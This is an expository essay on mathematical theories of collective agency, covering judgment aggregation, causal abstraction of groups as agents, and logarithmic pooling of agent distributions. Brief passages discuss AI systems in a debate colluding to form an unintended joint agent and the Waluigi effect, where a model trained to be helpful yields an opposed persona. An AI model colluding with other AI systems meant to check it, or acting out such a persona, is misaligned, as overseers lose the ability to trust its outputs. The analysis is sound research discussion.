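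If boundaries depend on the observer, so does overlap. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, two people carrying a stretcher overlap only if we count the stretcher as part of each. Whether we do matters little, because the stretcher makes no choices. The second commitment matters more for Bo. If we treat him as the source of his own actions, P and Q share a member who chooses, but if we think the committees control his actions, he is more like the stretcher.

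## When a group can be modelled as one agent with a goal

Cartesian frames and factored spaces can describe what committees P and Q are able to do, but not what either committee wants. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit thinks a theory of agents made of agents has to cover both. Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, sets three requirements for it:

- Agents at every level should be the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
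- The theory should be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where a superagent gains agency at the expense of its subagents.
- The objects should have something like goals and beliefs.

Kulveit counts something as an agent if we can describe it briefly and usefully in terms of what it believes and wants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of description taking the *intentional stance*. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than a physical description of the cat. We can often describe a corporation this way, but usually not a crowd in a shopping centre.

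Cartesian frames meet the requirement that one kind of object represent both a player and a team, since both have frames. But Kulveit thinks they are better suited to representing actions than beliefs or goals. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), he told the podcaster Daniel Filan that he would like to be able to write down that a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal, or that a cult wants its members to be more cultish. He had hoped someone would extend Cartesian frames to allow such statements, but as far as he could tell, nobody had.

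Kulveit uses a cult as an example of a superagent that takes agency away from its parts. We can't see the problem from utility functions alone, because the members approve of what they are doing and want what the cult wants. Cartesian frames can describe part of the problem. If joining means giving up options, the member is an additive subagent of the person they were before, and we can list the missing options. But a member who still has every option, and has only stopped wanting some of them, has the same frame as before. So Kulveit's criticism seems right for the cases that interest him most.

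### Three judges and an inconsistent court

Deriving a group's beliefs and goals from those of its members, for example by majority vote, is the easiest method, but it can fail. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows why. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

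| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | yes | no | no |
| **Judge 2** | no | yes | no |
| **Judge 3** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

The majority's row is inconsistent even though each judge's row is consistent. The defendant goes free if the court votes only on liability, but is liable if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them. Legal scholars called this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call it a *discursive dilemma*, because it can affect any group that reasons from shared premises.

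In another of their cases, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. They agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet two of the three accept each premise, so a group that decides each premise by majority vote and acts on the results will make the sacrifice even though every member opposes it.

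The dilemma can also build up over time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, its earlier decisions bear on the answer, regardless of what the majority now thinks about that question alone.

List and Pettit proved that other voting rules have the same problem. Suppose a group of at least two people has to judge two propositions, their conjunction, and the negation of that conjunction. No procedure can accept every combination of rational individual judgements, treat all members alike, treat all propositions alike, and always produce a rational set of collective judgements. In *Judgment Aggregation* (2018), Mongin calls this the first of a long list of impossibility theorems.

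A group can avoid this result by giving up one of these conditions. A court that votes on the premises and derives its judgement on liability from them no longer treats all propositions alike. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) instead restricts the patterns of disagreement. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all the yes votes are at one end and all the no votes at the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, so its judgements are as consistent as that person's. The three judges can't form such a line, because the votes on contract and breach require judge 3 to stand in the middle, but judge 3 is the only one who votes yes on liability.

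Kulveit told Filan that social choice typically produces a result of a different type from the members. This complaint applies less to judgement aggregation, where the members and the group each have a set of judgements, so the group's set could serve as one member's set in a larger group. His other complaint does apply, because the model represents how the members' views determine the group's but not what the group wants its members to think.

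The court's view on liability depends on its procedure as well as on its members. If we don't know a group's procedure, or if the group has no formal one, we may still be able to infer the group's aims from what it does.

### Ascribing a goal to a joint choice

A reader who reviewed Kulveit's post proposed a way to do this, and described it as an extremely simplistic toy model. Its ingredients are a set D of decisions, a set W of circumstances, a set O of outcomes, and a rule G that gives a probability distribution over outcomes for each decision and circumstance. A belief ζ gives a probability distribution over circumstances for each decision, and a utility function u gives a number for each outcome. We can ascribe the belief ζ and the utility u to an agent who chose d\* if d\* is the only decision that maximises

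E[u(o)], where w is drawn from ζ(d) and o from G(d, w).

If some belief and utility meet this condition, the decision has *intent*. The condition requires a unique maximum. Otherwise every decision would have intent, because we could always ascribe a utility function that gives every outcome the same number.

To apply the test to a group, we treat the members' joint choice as a single decision and add everyone else's choices to the circumstances. The frames for P and Q separate options from circumstances in the same way.

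In the reviewer's example, two people each choose heads, choose tails, or toss a fair coin. Suppose both toss. Either person's toss can have intent. The first person may want the results to match but expect the second to choose the opposite of any definite choice. Choosing heads or tails then has an expected utility of 0, while tossing the coin has 1/2. The second person may want the results to differ but expect the first to match any definite choice.

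If we treat the two people as one agent, there is nobody left to outguess them. They have nine joint choices:

| Joint choice | Number of such choices | Result | Collective intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both name a side** | 4 | one certain outcome | yes |
| **One names a side and the other tosses** | 4 | two equally likely outcomes | no |
| **Both toss** | 1 | four equally likely outcomes | no |

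The expected utility of tossing both coins is the average of the utilities of the four outcomes, which can't exceed the highest of them. So whatever the utility function, at least one definite joint choice is at least as good as tossing both coins. The two people therefore have no collective intent, though each has intent individually. If they both choose heads, they do have collective intent, because we can assign a utility of 1 to two heads and 0 to every other outcome.

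The example depends on each person believing that the other's choice varies with their own. Such beliefs resemble the unwanted columns in Garrabrant's sum, where Bob copies or opposes a move he can't see. Without them, the expected utility of tossing the coin is always exactly halfway between that of heads and that of tails, so tossing can't be uniquely best, and neither person would have intent individually either.

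Allowing these beliefs also makes the test too easy to pass. Suppose a group makes some choice, and the outcome includes an outsider's switch. We can ascribe to the group the sole aim of having that switch at 1, and the belief that the outsider will choose 1 if the group makes this choice and 0 otherwise. The group's actual choice is then uniquely best, whatever it was. So in the switches example, P and Q would pass even if everyone tossed coins.

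The idea seems more plausible in a case with more ordinary beliefs. Suppose that Bo and Di each have a button for the same alarm and both press. The outcome records only whether the alarm rings. If each wants it to ring and thinks the other won't press, then each has intent individually. But they don't have collective intent, because one press would have been enough, so no utility function makes pressing both buttons uniquely best. This seems like a reasonable way to distinguish two people who act separately from a team that divides up its work.

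The sets tested may overlap. In the world (0, 0, 0), we can ascribe to P the aim of having Ann's and Bo's switches at 0, and to Q the aim of having Bo's and Cy's at 0. Both committees pass, and their aims don't conflict, because the test starts from what everyone actually did and Bo's switch has only one actual setting. For the same reason, the test can't describe a simple disagreement over that switch. If Q wanted only to have Bo's switch at 1, leaving it at 0 was not Q's best choice, so we can't ascribe this aim to Q. A committee that doesn't get the setting it wants for Bo's switch either fails the test or passes with some other aim that it happened to achieve.

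A single choice is also weak evidence of a goal, because every setting of Ann's and Bo's switches is uniquely best for some utility function, even if neither of them ever thought about the committee. We would learn more by seeing whether the committee changes its choice when the situation changes.

### A group that responds as one agent would

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) bases its definition on such changes. Under this definition, a group is a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. The members don't need a leader, a shared intention or even the same aims. A jazz band, a school of fish and a market might all qualify.

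A *causal game* is a network of variables that represent decisions, chance events and utilities. Each variable has a *mechanism*, which determines how its value depends on the variables that feed into it. The mechanism of a chance event is a set of probabilities, and the mechanism of a decision is a policy. Mechanisms can respond to one another, as when someone changes policy because the payoffs have changed. A *solution* is a setting of all the mechanisms in which each one is consistent with the others.

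For example, two people choose between opera and football. If both go to the opera, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1, and these payoffs are swapped if both go to the football. If they go to different events, they get nothing. The game's solutions are its three Nash equilibria. In two of them the pair go to the same event, and in the third each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3.

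A decision is an *agent* with a given utility function if its policy is rational for that utility whatever the other mechanisms are. Jørgensen and colleagues usually take "rational" to mean a best response, but they allow other standards. Any decision is an agent if its utility never varies, so they call an agent *nontrivial* only if its policy differs between at least two situations. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees fails this condition because it does the same thing whatever happens.

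The last ingredient is causal abstraction. A modeller writes a detailed model M and a simpler model M\*, and assigns to each variable in M\* the variables in M that it stands for. Two translations connect the models. The map τ translates values, for example from Ann's and Bo's separate settings to one setting for P. The map ω translates *interventions*, which are changes that an experimenter makes to the mechanisms. M\* is an abstraction of M if, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

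τ(results of M under y) = results of M\* under ω(y).

A simple model is a valid abstraction of a detailed one if we get the same answer whether we intervene in the detailed model and simplify the results, or simplify the intervention and apply it to the simple model. If the detailed model has several solutions, the simple one must reproduce all of them and add no others. The abstraction is *strong* if every intervention in the simple model corresponds to one in the detailed model. A group is a collective agent when a valid simple model contains a decision that stands for the group and is an agent.

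A group can't always be modelled as one agent, even when its members all want the same thing. Jørgensen and colleagues test this with what amounts to the two-person matching game, with the same payoffs of 2 for matching at 1 and 1 for matching at 0. When each person best-responds to the other, the detailed model has two solutions, (0, 0) and (1, 1). One agent who controlled both switches would always choose (1, 1), so the single-agent model isn't an abstraction of the detailed model.

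The result changes if each person assumes that the other will adapt. Each then sees that choosing 1 can lead to a payoff of 2 while choosing 0 can lead only to 1, so both choose 1, as a single agent would. This is close to team reasoning. But if several combinations are equally good, the two people also need a coordinated way to break ties in order to act as one agent. For example, if they get 1 whenever their switches differ, both settings look equally promising to each person, and they can both choose 0.

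### An actor and its critic

In other cases the parts have different aims, and the whole has an aim that none of them has. One example is *actor-critic* algorithms, a common way to train AI systems by reward. The critic predicts the reward from each action and does better the closer its prediction is to the actual reward. The actor chooses an action and does better the higher the critic's prediction for it. Neither has the reward itself as its utility, but the pair seems to pursue it.

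Suppose that there are two actions and two possible states of the world. The action affects the state, and the state affects the reward:

| | Chance of state 1 | Critic's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 0** | 20% | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 |
| **Action 1** | 70% | 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66 |

These predictions are for a 10% chance of a reward in state 0 and a 90% chance in state 1. The actor chooses action 1. If an experimenter swaps the two chances, the critic's predictions change to 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that maximised the reward would make the same choice as the actor in each case.

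Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of these probabilities. A model with one reward-maximising agent and no critic is a strong abstraction of the model with an actor and a critic. This resolves the puzzle of why the actor and critic together have an incentive to influence the state, even though a standard graphical test, applied to each separately, suggests that neither does. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had already proposed the single-agent model in 2023, but did not show why it was valid.

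The proof relies on the critic being right about both actions, but the critic's utility depends only on its prediction for the action taken. Suppose the actor always takes action 0 and the critic wrongly predicts no reward for action 1. Neither can do better by changing alone, so this is also an equilibrium, but the pair no longer maximises the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude such cases by choosing the accurate critic from among those that are best responses. In practice, whether the pair acts as one agent may therefore depend on how much the actor explores.

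### When no new agent can emerge

Jørgensen and colleagues also give conditions under which a group can't be a nontrivial agent. Their Proposition 16 concerns a simple model that is a strong abstraction of a detailed one. A decision S\* in the simple model is not a nontrivial agent if

1. the translation keeps apart all the different values of the variables that feed directly into S\*; and
2. none of the parts that S\* stands for changes its mechanism in response to any other mechanism.

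The proof compares any two situations in the simple model. Both correspond to interventions in the detailed model because the abstraction is strong. By condition 2, the parts follow the same rules in both, so the same inputs lead to the same behaviour. By condition 1, the translation to the simple model doesn't mix different inputs together. S\* therefore has the same policy in both situations, so it is not a nontrivial agent.

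Condition 1 matters because a coarse description can make a fixed policy seem to change. For example, suppose a doorman always admits members and always refuses guests. If the simple model records only that someone arrived, the doorman will seem to become more welcoming whenever the share of members rises.

If Ann and Bo each leave their switch at 0 whatever the payoffs are, then P is not a nontrivial agent by the proposition, but it would still count as having a goal under the reviewer's toy model. Jørgensen and colleagues' definition seems better here, because P's behaviour does not depend on the supposed goal.

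Jørgensen and colleagues are mainly motivated by the possibility that several AI systems might together form an agent that nobody intended. They suggest that results like this could help rule out collusion between AI systems meant to argue against each other in a debate. But the proposition covers only systems whose policies stay fixed. Debaters that adapt to each other or to their rewards violate condition 2, so the proposition doesn't establish whether they can be modelled as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first example and say that a more complete theory is needed.

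### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Real groups rarely behave exactly like one agent, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how close a group comes. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on a pollution level q, and citizen i of country c has the utility

a q − b q² − d Q²,

where Q is the total pollution of all five countries and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's total. The experimenter makes pollution less attractive to some citizens by lowering a, as a tax or an advertising campaign might do.

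In the detailed model, the result is an equilibrium among all the citizens. The simple model has five agents, the countries, each with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. Jørgensen and colleagues train a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, and test it on 500 other sets. They compare it with a baseline that always predicts the result for unchanged preferences.

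The tests cover three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, payments make it worthwhile for citizens to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Under median voting, the country chooses the median of its citizens' preferred levels. Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn at random decides for the country. Each error below is summed across the five countries and averaged over the tests.

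| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VCG** | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| **Median** | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| **Random dictator** | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

The VCG result was certain to be good, because adding utilities of this form gives another utility of the same form. Each country is therefore exactly a single agent under this rule, and the remaining 5% of the error comes from the network's imperfect learning. This makes the result a useful check on the method rather than a discovery about voting.

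The median result looks more informative, since nobody adds up the citizens' utilities. But the chosen utility form is flexible enough to fit almost anything. In equilibrium, country c's pollution is

q_c = α_c/2 − δ_c Q,

where α_c reflects how much the country gains from polluting and δ_c how much it minds the world's total. The simulation estimates δ_c separately and lets the network choose α_c after seeing the changes to all 1,000 citizens. For any five pollution levels whatever, the network could reproduce them exactly by setting α_c = 2(q_c + δ_c Q) for each country. A low error thus shows that pollution is a predictable function of the changes, but not yet that the countries are pursuing goals. It would help to compare the results with a network that predicts pollution directly, without treating countries as agents.

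The random dictator's result is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. After the draw, each country behaves exactly like a single agent, its dictator. The network predicts pollution badly because it has no information about who the dictator will be. A country with a new dictator each time may not be a stable agent, but the size of the error mostly reflects the randomness of the draw.

A stricter test would fix both α_c and δ_c for one country, change only the preferences of citizens elsewhere, and check whether the country responds as predicted. Jørgensen and colleagues use changes of this kind to estimate δ_c, but the table reports errors for changes in every country at once. They call the simulation a proof of concept, and it does show how to treat collective agency as a matter of degree. It doesn't show that real countries are agents, or that median voting makes them agents.

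### Two abstractions for two committees

The definition of an abstraction (Definition 13) requires the variables in the simple model to stand for *disjoint* sets of variables in the detailed one. P stands for Ann's and Bo's decisions, and Q for Bo's and Cy's, so P and Q can't both appear in one simple model. Bo can't appear beside P either, although he is in the detailed model from which we get P. The function that regroups players in open games with agency also rules out overlapping committees, since it sends Bo to only one.

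A modeller could instead use two abstractions of the same detailed model, one with P and Cy as agents and another with Ann and Q. This sometimes works perfectly. Suppose that each switch has a target setting, which the experimenter can change, and that everyone gets one point for every switch on target. Ann, Bo and Cy will each set their own switch to its target, so P and Q each behave exactly like one agent that wants as many switches on target as possible. Both are nontrivial agents because they respond when the targets change. Both simple models also refer back to the same detailed one, so we can see that Bo is part of each committee. Separate normal-form games for P and Q don't record this overlap.

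However, we can't intervene on Bo alone in either simple model. To change P's policy, the experimenter has to set both Ann's and Bo's policies, and to change Q's, both Bo's and Cy's. So we can't ask in either model what would happen if only Bo changed his mind, although his choice makes the overlap nontrivial. We also can't ask how P would respond to a new policy for Q, since no simple model contains both P and Q.

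The two committees can't have goals that require different choices from Bo either, at least if both abstractions are exact. Suppose P gets a point when Bo's switch is at 0, Q gets one when it is at 1, and neither cares about anything else. Each model has to reproduce what Bo actually does. If he chooses 0, Q hasn't made its best response, and if he chooses 1, P hasn't. So at most one committee can be an agent with the goal we gave it. If Bo chooses 0 on some days and 1 on others, neither can.

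Approximate abstractions are more promising here. If Bo sides with P seven times out of ten, a model that treats P as an agent will predict his switch better than one that treats Q as an agent, and comparing the two models' errors would show which committee usually wins. But the comparison would be meaningful only if the modeller fixed the committees' goals in advance, instead of adjusting them to fit each result, as the simulated countries allow.

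Modelling a group as one agent only partly meets Kulveit's requirements. The whole and its parts are the same kind of object and have goals, but a company and its employees belong to different models. We can't express that the company wants its employees to be more loyal unless we treat their loyalty as separate from the decisions that make up the company.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest translating their theory into a framework such as Garrabrant's factored space models. This could remove the restriction to disjoint groups, because P's choice and Q's choice can both be variables in a factored space even though their histories share Bo's switch. But the test for a best response requires P to change Bo's setting while Q's choice stays fixed, which P still can't do. The translated theory would therefore need a different account of what it means for overlapping agents to respond rationally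 to each other.

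## Agents as probability distributions that combine

A Cartesian frame lists what an agent can do but not what it wants. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) do roughly the reverse. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes and interpret a high probability as the agent favouring that outcome. They represent a group as another distribution over the same outcomes, calculated from its members' distributions.

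More exactly, agent i gives each outcome o a positive probability Pᵢ(o), and its welfare if o happens is log Pᵢ(o). Each member of a group has a weight βᵢ, and the weights sum to 1. The group's distribution is the *logarithmic pool*

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. In other words, we take a weighted geometric average of the members' probabilities for each outcome and then rescale.

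The more familiar *linear pool* is the weighted average β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o). It works like a random dictator, in which one member is picked at random and the outcome is drawn from that member's distribution. The two pools differ most when one member gives an outcome zero probability. The logarithmic pool then also gives it zero, which amounts to a veto, while the linear pool gives it a positive probability as long as some other member does.

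Lee and colleagues prefer the logarithmic pool partly because it follows from averaging welfare. Exponentiating the weighted average of the members' log probabilities and rescaling the result (an operation called *softmax*) gives the logarithmic pool. Most neural networks that choose among outputs, including language models, also end with a softmax, which turns each output's score into a probability. When several parts of a network each add to these scores, the network's output is a logarithmic pool of the parts' distributions.

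Other arguments for geometric pooling don't involve agency. *Support for geometric pooling* considers people who share a prior and then privately learn different things. Under standard assumptions, geometric pooling can agree with Bayesian updating in this setting, but linear pooling can't except in trivial cases. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) collects a wider family of methods that tend to maximise an expected logarithm, including Nash bargaining and Kelly betting.

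Since a pool is itself a distribution, a group can join a larger group. Suppose a company's sales department has a weight of 0.6 and is an equal pool of a manager and an assistant. If we replace the department with these two people, each with a weight of 0.3, the company's distribution stays the same. This meets Jan Kulveit's requirement that agents at every level be the same kind of object, and the objects represent something like goals.

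### Ngo's scale-free programme

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, wants a *scale-free* theory of agency, meaning one that holds for countries, companies, people, and the competing drives inside a person. He thinks neither of the two leading candidates is enough.

The first is expected utility theory, where the standard way to merge several agents is to take a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how many cakes they get, and value every cake equally. The merged agent gives all the cakes to whoever has the larger weight, or, if the weights are equal, doesn't care who gets them. Alice and Bob might want it to divide the cakes fairly, but no choice of weights makes it value fairness.

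The second is *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience that treats goals as a kind of prediction. Ngo likes that it unifies goals and beliefs, but as far as he can tell it has no account of strategic conflict between a single agent's goals. He would rather describe an agent as a coalition of subagents that both compete and cooperate, where each subagent may itself be a coalition. The logarithmic pool makes a small part of this programme precise.

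### What a member gains by joining

Lee and colleagues measure the benefit of membership by the *welfare gap*

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

The first term is member i's average welfare when the group's distribution determines the outcome, and the second is its average welfare when its own distribution does. A positive difference means that the member is better off in the group.

For example, two agents with equal weights both favour outcome A but disagree about B and C:

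| Outcome | First agent | Second agent | Geometric average | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9375 |
| **B** | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03125 |
| **C** | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03125 |

The geometric averages sum to 0.96, so we divide each by 0.96 to get the pool. The first agent's average welfare is about −0.358 alone and −0.318 in the group, a gain of about 0.04. The second agent gains the same amount.

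Both agents gain because the pool shifts probability toward A, which they already agree on. Each agent lowers the probability of the other's second choice, and some of the probability this frees goes to A. Compared with the first agent's own distribution, the pool moves nearly 6 percentage points away from B, 3.75 to A and the rest to C. The agent gains 0.086 from the shift to A and loses 0.047 from the shift to C. A linear pool would give (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), leaving A unchanged, and each agent would lose about 0.09.

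The gain depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If we merge B and C into "not A" before pooling, both agents have the distribution (0.90, 0.10), so the pool does too and nobody gains. If we pool first and merge afterwards, A has a probability of 0.9375. The group is more confident of A only because its members distinguish B from C. Linear pooling gives the same answer in either order.

### When everyone can gain

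The welfare gap can also be written as

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P departs from Pᵢ and is never negative, so a member can gain only if the group's distribution is less spread out than its own.

This rules out joint gains under linear pooling. A linear average of different distributions has more entropy than the members have on average. It therefore has more entropy than the member with the least entropy, and that member is worse off.

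With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't benefit everyone either. Let xᵢ be the probability that agent i gives the first outcome, and x the probability that the group gives it. The gap is then

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)),

so an agent gains only if the group leans further toward its favourite than it does itself. But x always lies between x₁ and x₂. If the agents have the same favourite, the keener one loses, and if they have different favourites, both lose. For example, agents at 80% and 90% pool to about 86%, so the first gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.09. Lee and colleagues prove this for two agents. The reasoning extends to larger groups, because the pool lies between the two most extreme members and at least one of them must lose.

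With three or more outcomes, the members can share a favourite and disagree about the rest. The general proof builds such a group for any number n of agents. Each agent gives nearly all its probability to a shared outcome, a small probability ε to its own private outcome, and a far smaller one, εⁿ⁺¹, to each of the other agents' private outcomes. The pool gives the private outcomes almost no probability. Each member's entropy exceeds the group's by an amount of order ε log(1/ε), while the divergence is only of order ε, so every member gains if ε is small enough. This construction uses n + 1 outcomes, but three are enough for a group of any size, because we can copy the two agents in the example and divide their weights among the copies without changing the pool or any of the gaps.

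Some groups of agents can't all benefit from combining, whatever their weights are. Suppose three people each give 90% probability to a different outcome and 5% to each of the other two. Each person gains only if the group gives their favourite outcome more than 90%, which can happen for at most one of them. Lee and colleagues use agents of this kind to prove that some collections of agents are incompatible.

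Alice and Bob are incompatible too, at least with equal weights. Suppose there are ten cakes, and each person's log probability for a division rises by the same amount with every cake they get. The pool then makes all eleven divisions equally likely. Both lose, because a uniform distribution is as spread out as possible and nobody gains by joining it. So the logarithmic pool doesn't supply the fairness that Ngo found missing from expected utility theory. It also doesn't reward honesty, which he wants too, because a member can double its exponent in the pool by reporting the squares of its probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1.

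### Splitting an agent into subagents

A member can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. Suppose the first agent in the example consists of two equally weighted subagents with distributions of about (0.908, 0.091, 0.001) and (0.826, 0.083, 0.092). These pool to (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), so replacing the agent with its subagents doesn't change the larger group's distribution, which is therefore scale-free in Ngo's sense. But whether everyone benefits depends on whether we count agents or their subagents. The first subagent loses about 0.07 because it gives C a probability of one in 1,000, while the group gives it one in 32. The second gains 0.25. Lee and colleagues prove that some split of this kind exists for any group whose members all gain.

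Their most general result about splitting is that any agent with positive probabilities can be written as a pool of any number of subagents, all different from one another and from the original. To prove it, we choose all but one of the subagents freely, then choose the last so that the pool equals the original agent. For example, if we split P into two equally weighted subagents and choose Q as one, the other is P²/Q, rescaled to sum to 1.

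For instance, the group in the example gives A, B and C probabilities in the ratio 30 : 1 : 1. We could give one subagent the ratio 1 : 30 : 1, so that it favours B as strongly as the group favours A. The other must then have the ratio 27,000 : 1 : 30. This pair pools to the same group as the original pair.

A decomposition that always exists can't be evidence that the parts are real. We can write 12 as 5 + 7 or as 100 − 88, but we can't learn from this where a dozen eggs came from. The theorem is still a useful check on the formalism because it means no agent is too simple to have parts.

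We might accept only splits in which every subagent gains. This would exclude the subagent that favours B, which loses about 3.1, but it wouldn't leave a unique answer. The same group is also a pool of agents with ratios 60 : 4 : 1 and 60 : 1 : 4, each of which gains about 0.017.

The requirement doesn't always exclude trivial splits either. Lee and colleagues show that near-copies of a group usually can't all gain, because their gains cancel to a first approximation. Their theorem makes an exception for cases where every first-order gain is zero. In one such case, two agents with the ratios 33 : 1.21 : 1 and 33 : 1 : 1.21 are almost identical to the group, yet each gains about 0.0003.

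Ngo hopes that researchers will eventually find subagents by searching a network's weights and activations. They would need such internal evidence because the same output distribution can be divided into subagents in endlessly many ways. For example, it would help to find a component that researchers can alter separately and that changes the output as the theory predicts. An ensemble of separately trained networks is an easy case because we know its parts in advance.

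### A benevolent persona and its opposite

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the *Waluigi effect*, the observation that after a language model is trained to be helpful, for example, users may find it easier to draw out the opposite behaviour. They represent the model as a pool of personas, including a benevolent one called Luigi, and suppose that training raises Luigi's weight but keeps the pool close to where it started. They prove that, to a first approximation, some persona opposed to Luigi must then gain weight, provided that the permitted change is small enough and no persona aligned with Luigi loses weight. Luigi's extra weight alone would move the pool further than the limit allows, so something has to offset this, though a looser limit would remove the need. A second theorem shows that, for the same small change to the model, bringing out an opposed persona, Waluigi, and then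 suppressing it can reduce the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. This holds if Waluigi adds a relevant direction of change that the existing personas lack, because the wider choice of adjustments then includes a better one. The theorem doesn't count any harm done while Waluigi is active. Both results are proofs about pools of distributions, not experiments on trained models. Lee and colleagues say that the personas need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a real network, and that "persona" is only a heuristic name for a component of the pool.

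### The committees as distributions

To apply the theory to the three switches, we give Ann, Bo and Cy each a distribution over the eight worlds. Committee P is the pool of Ann and Bo, and Q is the pool of Bo and Cy. Both committees fit into one model without contradiction. We can also pool P and Q, and with equal weights at each step, this gives Ann and Cy a weight of 1/4 each and Bo 1/2. This seems to improve on the tensor of P and Q, which had no circumstances.

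However, the distributions represent only what the agents favour, not which switches they set. Suppose everyone has the matching game's utilities of 2, 1 and 0. A softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.46 for (1, 1, 1), 0.17 for (0, 0, 0) and 0.06 for each of the other six worlds. Ann, Bo, Cy, P, Q and the group of three all have this distribution. In the theory they are therefore all the same agent, although Ann sets one switch and P sets two.

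We can't tell from the distributions for P and Q that Bo belongs to both committees, even when people want different things. Given P's distribution, we can choose any positive distribution as one member and solve for the other, so Cy's distribution qualifies as a component of P just as well as Bo's. The same is true of Q, and any two groups have every possible component in common. A modeller would have to record separately that Bo went into both pools, whereas we could recover Bo from the frames for P and Q.

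The conflict over Bo's switch also returns when the distributions are used to choose actions. Lee and colleagues model an agent's actions as samples from its distribution. Suppose Bo's switch is at 0 with probability 0.9 under P's distribution and 0.2 under Q's. A single setting of the switch can't be sampled from both distributions. P's distribution also covers Cy's switch, which nobody on P controls. The theory suits a network that produces a single output better than it suits committees whose members each control part of the result.

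### Predicting an outcome and wanting it

A doctor may think a patient has a 90% chance of dying and still strongly want the patient to live. No single probability distribution can represent both attitudes. Lee and colleagues base their approach on active inference, in which an agent whose prediction fails can either revise it or act to make it come true. On this view, a goal is a prediction so hard to revise that the agent acts instead.

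Whether this accounts for desire is controversial. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* argues that we can't explain behaviour without distinguishing beliefs from desires, because they have different *directions of fit*. An agent does well to adjust its beliefs to fit the world, whereas its desires are satisfied when the world fits them. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue that *predictive processing*, the broader family of theories in which the mind works by reducing errors in its predictions, can either posit few kinds of mental state or fully explain agency, but not both. If such a theory adds a separate place for desire, it comes to resemble older approaches such as reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory.

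Clark replies in *Beyond desire?* that desires are webs of prior "beliefs" that shape an agent's predictions. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) also considers the dichotomy unnecessary, and defines desire as an inference from the agent's general emotional state to its confidence in particular courses of action. But even if every desire is a kind of prediction, some predictions, such as the doctor's, clearly aren't desires.

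Lee and colleagues start with separate functions for belief and welfare, and only later set welfare equal to log probability. Suppose two pessimists want opposite outcomes, and each gives a 90% probability to the outcome the other wants. Pooling their beliefs with equal weight gives each outcome 50%, so both are better off if the pool determines what happens. Lee and colleagues prove a general version for any number of agents. The result that agents can't all gain when there are only two outcomes therefore depends on treating agents' predictions as their preferences.

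The assumption is more natural for a language model, because the probability it gives to the next word is normally also the probability that it will write that word. Lee and colleagues' main argument is that training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that actually occurs. But training uses the logarithm to adjust the model to fixed text, whereas the welfare gap uses it to compare different ways of determining the outcome while holding an agent's distribution fixed.

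Judged by the welfare gap, an agent does best if its most probable outcome is certain. The first agent in the example would gain 0.25 if A were certain and 0.23 by squaring its own probabilities and rescaling them, compared with 0.04 from joining the second agent. So joining helps the agent only because we assume that, left alone, it would keep its original distribution, which is worse by its own standard. This assumption is reasonable if 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 are forecasts or habits, but it is hard to see why an agent that wanted A most, and could choose its probabilities, would keep them.
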